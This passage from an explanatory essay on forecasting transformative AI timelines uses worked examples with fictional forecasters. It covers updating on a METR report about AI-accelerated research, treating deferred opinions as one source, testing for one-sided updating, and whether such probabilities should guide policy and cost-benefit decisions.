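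If she had applied the factor of two directly to her 15%, she would have got 26%. That would be a mistake, because it ignores futures in which a SAR arrives but TED-AI doesn't follow in time, and the same report would have appeared in those futures too.

Cotra and Tadepalli would disagree about the last column of the table. A reader who trusts METR's reasons for crediting AI will think METR was unlikely to write this report if more experiments were the main cause. With chances of 70%, 10% and 5%, the report is three times as likely if a SAR is coming, and Ines reaches 28%. A reader who thinks METR couldn't easily tell the two causes apart might choose 50%, 50% and 20%. The factor is then only 1.4, and she reaches 19%.

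Mowshowitz would ask how much she already knew. Suppose she had already taken account of Anthropic's earlier statements in her 15%, so that she gave a large and lasting speed-up a 70% chance if a SAR was coming and a 30% chance if it wasn't, and split the remaining probability between the other explanations. The report then multiplies her odds by about 1.5, which brings her to 20%.

The table also lets her check Tadepalli's complaint about one-sided changes. Before 5 November, by her own figures, a report like METR's had a 31% chance. If it raises her forecast from 15% to 23%, any other result should on average have lowered it to 11%. If she can't imagine having lowered her forecast after a dull report, she has raised it too much after this one.

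#### The last step

METR's report could affect the last step indirectly. If a SAR now seems likely in the summer of 2027 instead of December, TED-AI has more of the year in which to follow. If Ines raises the last step from 50% to 65% for this reason, she gets 30%. But if the argument about data from other fields persuades her to lower it to 25%, she gets 12%, which is less than she started with. The range from 12% to 30% is twice as wide as the range she got by arguing about how to read the report.

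#### Opinions that rest on the same report

Ines has also read Lifland and colleagues, Christiano, Mowshowitz and Häggström. If she treats each of their opinions as new evidence that is 1.5 times as likely when TED-AI is coming as when it isn't, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 four times, and her probability rises from 23% to 60%. Much of that increase would come from counting METR's report repeatedly. Lifland and colleagues name it as their main source, and Häggström relies partly on Christiano. She can learn from them only what they know besides the report, such as Christiano's experience of the field or the AI Futures Project's modelling.

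She therefore treats the people who expect TED-AI soon as one source. She puts their view at 45%, based on the 35–65% and Christiano's third. These forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down, and she thinks there is a 10% chance of a slowdown strong enough to prevent TED-AI before 2028, so she lowers the figure to 40%. She treats the sceptics as another source. Erdil's 20% covers a year more than her question does, so she guesses 8% for the end of 2027. Her own 23% is the third source. She can't tell which source is best, so she weights them equally and gets 24%.

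The next table changes one choice at a time.

| Choice | Her own figure | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 23% | 24% |
| She trusts METR's reasons for crediting AI | 28% | 25% |
| She thinks METR couldn't tell AI's help from more experiments | 19% | 22% |
| She had already counted Anthropic's statements | 20% | 23% |
| An early SAR raises the last step to 65% | 30% | 26% |
| A shortage of data lowers the last step to 25% | 12% | 20% |
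| She averages log-odds instead of probabilities | 23% | 21% |
| She counts eight optimists, three sceptics and herself as 12 separate votes | 23% | 31% |
| She leaves out the sceptics | 23% | 32% |
| She leaves out those who expect TED-AI soon | 23% | 16% |

("Optimists" here means only people who expect fast progress. Several of them are frightened by it.)

Her choice of whom to listen to moves the combined forecast by up to 16 points, while her reading of METR's report, the focus of most of the public argument, moves it by three. The gap is this large partly because she gives her own figure only a third of the weight. A forecaster who trusted her own analysis more would see larger differences in the rows above, but her choice of whom to listen to would still matter more than her reading of the report.

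The redactions matter less to her forecast than one might expect. If Anthropic published everything, and it proved that AI was causing a large and lasting speed-up, her probability of a SAR before 2028 would rise to 68%. But her own figure for TED-AI would be only 34%, because she would still give the last step a 50% chance of happening in time.

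## Recording, reporting and acting on the forecast

Ruth's independent impression is a 60% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2028, and her all-things-considered belief is 32%. Anyone acting on her advice should use the 32%, because it takes account of everything she knows. The 60% is better for pooling with other forecasts, because the 32% already includes the views of Lifland, Kokotajlo and LEAP's panel, who will probably be in the pool themselves. If she publishes one number without explaining it, some readers will use it for the wrong purpose.

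So she writes: "My forecast is 60% based on the evidence I have examined, and 32% when I also count other people's opinions. For the second figure, I gave 60% of the weight to forecasters who extend trends, mainly Kokotajlo and Lifland, and 40% to a forecast of slower progress based on LEAP's panel."

A person can form an independent impression after already adopting someone else's opinion. *Six Roles for Inclination*, a philosophy paper about much the same idea, describes someone who sees a better logician's answer before she tries the problem herself. She believes that answer at first, but her own view is whatever she gets when she works through the problem. Likewise, Ruth's impression could still be 60% if she had read LEAP's results before she saw METR's chart.

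### Chains of deference

Suppose one forecaster works on a question for months and arrives at 60%. Ten people who trust her also say 60% when asked. Three others study the question independently and say 10%, 15% and 20%. A listener who averages all 14 answers gets 50%, and it seems to him that eleven people disagree with three. If the ten had said whom they were following, he would have counted four opinions, which average 26%.

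Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that something similar had happened among people who worry about AI, and that most of their forecasts might go back to about ten people. One reader recalled that in 2018 over a dozen people told him AI would soon pass a certain threshold because smart people they trusted thought so. When he asked further, he traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the others' agreement had added no evidence beyond his opinion.

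Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, asked 91 users of two online forums whom they deferred to most. They named themselves and Ajeya Cotra each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky came next. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depended on similar arguments. Anyone could answer the survey, and people may like to claim a view of their own, so actual deference was probably higher.

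People can also defer without noticing. Another of Clarke's readers pointed out that someone who hears a respected researcher give technical reasons for an early date may think the reasons persuaded her, when she was trusting the researcher. Ruth can check for this by asking whether the same reasons would have convinced her if a stranger had given them.

Clarke recommends saying in a sentence or two where a forecast came from. Even "I honestly don't know who to defer to" is useful, because the listener then knows not to count the speaker as another source.

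### When everyone defers

Deferring to a better judge can make a group's answer less accurate even though it makes each person's answer more accurate. *Six Roles for Inclination* describes a team of five that settles yes-or-no logic problems by majority vote. The best member, Violet, is right 90% of the time and each of the others 75%, and their mistakes are independent. If they all vote for their own answers, the team is right about 93% of the time. If they all copy Violet, the average member's accuracy rises from 78% to 90%, but the team's falls to 90%.

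With these figures, the team is still right 93% of the time if one member copies Violet. If a second member copies her, the team's accuracy falls to Violet's own, because her answer then has three of the five votes and the other two members can never outvote her. The paper advises members to vote for their own answers while believing that Violet is probably right. This advice fails when the gap in ability is very large, for example if Violet is right 99% of the time and a teammate 60%.

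The loss can be bigger when people announce forecasts one after another. Suppose ten equally good forecasters estimate some quantity, with independent errors. The first announces her own estimate, and each later forecaster gives 80% of the weight to the average of the earlier announcements and 20% to her own estimate. The tenth forecaster's typical error is about 41% smaller than if she had relied on her own estimate. But the typical error of the average of all ten announcements is 68% of a single estimate's, compared with 32% if everyone had announced her own estimate. The first forecaster's estimate gets two-thirds of the weight in that average, so it is only about as accurate as the average of two independent estimates.

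If people publish their own impressions but rely on the average when they act, they don't have to choose between helping themselves and helping the group. *EA Concepts* recommends sharing initial impressions in group discussions for this reason, even when the speaker no longer believes them. Someone who has thought about AGI for only ten minutes should probably say that she has no impression worth counting.

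### Saying in advance what would change the forecast

Ruth also writes down which results would raise or lower her 32% forecast, and by how much. She has already done this for the month-long legal cases, where success by the end of 2027 would raise it to 56% and failure would lower it to 16%. For METR's 50% time horizon, she uses three outcomes.

| Longest 50% horizon by the end of 2027 | Chance | Forecast afterwards |
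|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 hours | 20% | 48% |
| 400 to 1,000 hours | 60% | 32% |
| Under 400 hours | 20% | 16% |

The later forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is, average 32%. If the horizon reaches 600 hours and she feels more confident, she can check the table and see that she had already accounted for this. She also notes that she can't apply the full change from both questions, because an AI that does well on METR's tasks is more likely to do well on the legal cases.

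Few forecasters publish anything this specific. Kokotajlo and colleagues come fairly close in their spring update, which moves Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and lists the reasons, including a cut in his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Readers can see what changed, but they can't check whether he would have moved his median as far in the other direction after slow progress.

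#### A date for reconsidering

It helps to set a date for reviewing the whole argument. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 forum post, suggested that people who fear an AI catastrophe should seriously reconsider their focus on it if the situation in January 2028 still feels "basically like it does today", a condition the author admitted was hard to define. A commenter objected to the date because most people he knew with short timelines thought 2032–2037 was the most likely period. An uneventful 2027 would be weak evidence against their forecasts.

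The same date is now a much better test of some forecasts. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so they should lose a good deal of credibility if it doesn't.

Ruth will review her forecast on 31 January 2028, when she will know the results of the legal cases and METR's measurements. If AI has failed at the legal work and the horizon is under 400 hours, she will reconsider her assumption that ten months of work on METR's tasks is enough for most remote jobs. If AI has succeeded and the horizon is over 1,000 hours, she will ask whether she gave the slow camp too much weight. She writes both plans down now because she may later be tempted to re-examine only the results she dislikes.

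### Testing for one-sided updating

A forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, and checking this can reveal a bad forecast before any new evidence arrives. In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes breaking this rule. He had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. These estimates implied a risk of about 8% if such AI did exist. When he imagined facing machines that outperformed people at science and strategy, he expected to be far more worried than that, so he concluded that 5% had been too low.

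The mistake is easy to make with small probabilities. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million. This person sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. That possibility alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, so the original estimate should have been at least ten times higher. Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, so even people who work with probabilities professionally can miss this.

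A forecaster can follow the rule and still predict which way her forecast will move. Gregory Lewis (2023) explains in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that the rule constrains only the average of her possible future forecasts. Suppose Ruth's 32% consists of a 7% chance that TED-AI arrives by the end of 2027 and a 25% chance that it arrives in 2028. If nothing else changes, there is a 93% chance that her forecast will have drifted down to 27% by the end of 2027, and a 7% chance that it will have jumped to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 32%, so a month-after-month decline in her forecast does not show that she has made an error.

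A steady trend is also not a reason to jump to where it seems to be heading. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* gives similar examples, and a commenter adds that a forecaster who has counted the same evidence several times may already have moved too far and should move partway back. Tadepalli could be right to complain about the changes of mind in November for this reason, but the direction of the changes can't prove it.

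Lewis recommends checking a long record of forecasts instead. If a forecaster is calibrated even on forecasts she has revised several times, her revisions are probably sound. If her first forecasts are well calibrated but her later ones are increasingly underconfident, she is reacting too slowly.

The size of a forecaster's changes can also show whether she overreacts to news. If she is consistent and starts at probability p, the squares of her changes until the question resolves add up, on average, to p(1 − p). Starting from 32%, that is 0.22. If she goes from 32% to 60%, then to 30%, 55% and finally 0%, her total is 0.53. One such total could be bad luck, but similar totals on question after question mean that she overreacts.

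Ruth should be careful not to conclude that she was ahead of the many people who moved towards early dates in November. Lewis imagines a crowd that correctly gives each of ten events a 90% chance, while an overconfident forecaster gives each 99%. Nine of the events happen. On those nine, the crowd gradually moves towards the forecaster, so she looks like the better judge. Yet her Brier score is 0.098 and the crowd's is 0.090, which makes her slightly worse.

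### Should forecasts like these guide public policy?

A minister who acts on Ruth's 32% forecast may have to impose burdens on people who disagree with it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction can't justify such burdens.

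They consider three ways to defend such a number. A forecaster can use the frequency of similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past is much like extinction from AI. She can use a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which in this case they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

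A good record elsewhere doesn't help much, they say, because exaggerating tiny risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, it would take about a trillion questions for their Brier scores to show reliably who is better.

That figure exaggerates the difficulty, because about 80,000 questions are enough if both forecasters answer the same ones, or about 800 if all the events are less than 1% likely. But waiting for 800 questions to resolve would still take a long time, and none of the events would be much like extinction. The problem matters much less for forecasts between 10% and 40%, where errors show up in scores far sooner.

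Their other argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and "these forecasters think so" isn't one. This argument applies even if the forecasters are right.

Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI milestones if the milestones are meaningful. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the forecast but thought it nearly useless, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. Ruth's claim avoids that weakness because it is about doing real jobs. But no earlier event closely resembles TED-AI, a problem her claim shares with extinction forecasts.

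#### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could know that if the risk is so hard to estimate. This is a serious problem for them, because a government that leaves AI alone is also relying on a guess about what will happen. Hickman makes a related point about words, citing a study in which 23 NATO officers interpreted phrases such as "almost certainly" very differently. An official who calls a risk "negligible" therefore still has some probability in mind, but nobody else can tell what it is.

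Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear more of the burden of proof and have to justify their numbers first. This is persuasive for ordinary regulation, but less so when inaction could also do great harm to people who never agreed to the risk.

#### What slow science protects

In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the risk but has more sympathy for their argument than most people who share her worries do. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even though a good reasoner would give them some weight. Scientists similarly demand evidence strong enough to convince people who started with different opinions, and they rely on rules such as peer review because nobody can check whether a researcher is honest. Cotra thinks that if governments stopped insisting on such evidence, vaccine bans and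 other crank policies would be more likely to follow than careful regulation of AI.

Cautious rules like these cause delay. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, roughly eighty years before scientists reached a consensus. AI changes much faster than the climate. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study the tools of late 2025, some programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on, because they didn't want to risk working without AI. Cotra believes that for AI, such rules have "a serious chance of getting us killed".

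Arrhenius is a convenient example, though, because we now know he was right. Plenty of other speculation from the 1890s was wrong, and a government of the time would have had trouble telling the difference. Cotra doesn't propose dropping the rules. She hopes researchers can reach agreement much faster than they did about the climate, since with every new model they can test more and see whose predictions were better.

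Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader who challenged them added that the policies should also make sense if the risk is high. Few people would object to such policies, so officials should find out whether a probability estimate would change what they do before they argue about it.

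### When the difference between 10% and 40% matters

Suppose a labour ministry is considering three measures in case TED-AI causes mass lay-offs. One adviser gives TED-AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and another gives it 40% (the figures are invented). A measure that costs C and saves S if TED-AI arrives is worth taking when the probability of arrival is above C/S.

| Measure | Cost | Saving if TED-AI arrives | Worth it above | At 10% | At 40% |
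|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey employers monthly about which jobs AI is doing | $2 million | $100 million | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Build a benefits system that can handle mass lay-offs | $50 million | $250 million | 20% | No | Yes |
| Retrain a million office workers in advance | $6 billion | $10 billion | 60% | No | No |

The advisers' disagreement doesn't affect the decision on the survey or the retraining. It matters only for the benefits system, which on average loses $25 million at 10% and gains $50 million at 40%. If the ministry can't tell which adviser is better, it should use 25% and build the system.

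The table also shows why Ruth has to label her two numbers. At 32%, she would advise against the retraining. An official who mistook her 60% impression for her final view would think the retraining was just about worth the $6 billion.

Comparing total costs and savings doesn't show whether a measure is fair. The survey costs each taxpayer very little, but a ban on releasing AI models openly would restrict particular companies and researchers, who could fairly ask for better evidence than a forecast barely above the threshold.

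The ministry may also be able to wait. At Ruth's 32%, building the system now is worth $30 million on average. If the ministry waits for the result of the legal cases, there is a 40% chance that her forecast will rise to 56%, which would make the system worth $90 million. Otherwise her forecast will fall to 16% and the ministry won't build it. Waiting is worth 0.4 × $90 million, or $36 million on average, which is $6 million more than building now. But that assumes the ministry can still finish the system in time. If the system takes a year to build, a decision at the end of 2027 may be too late.
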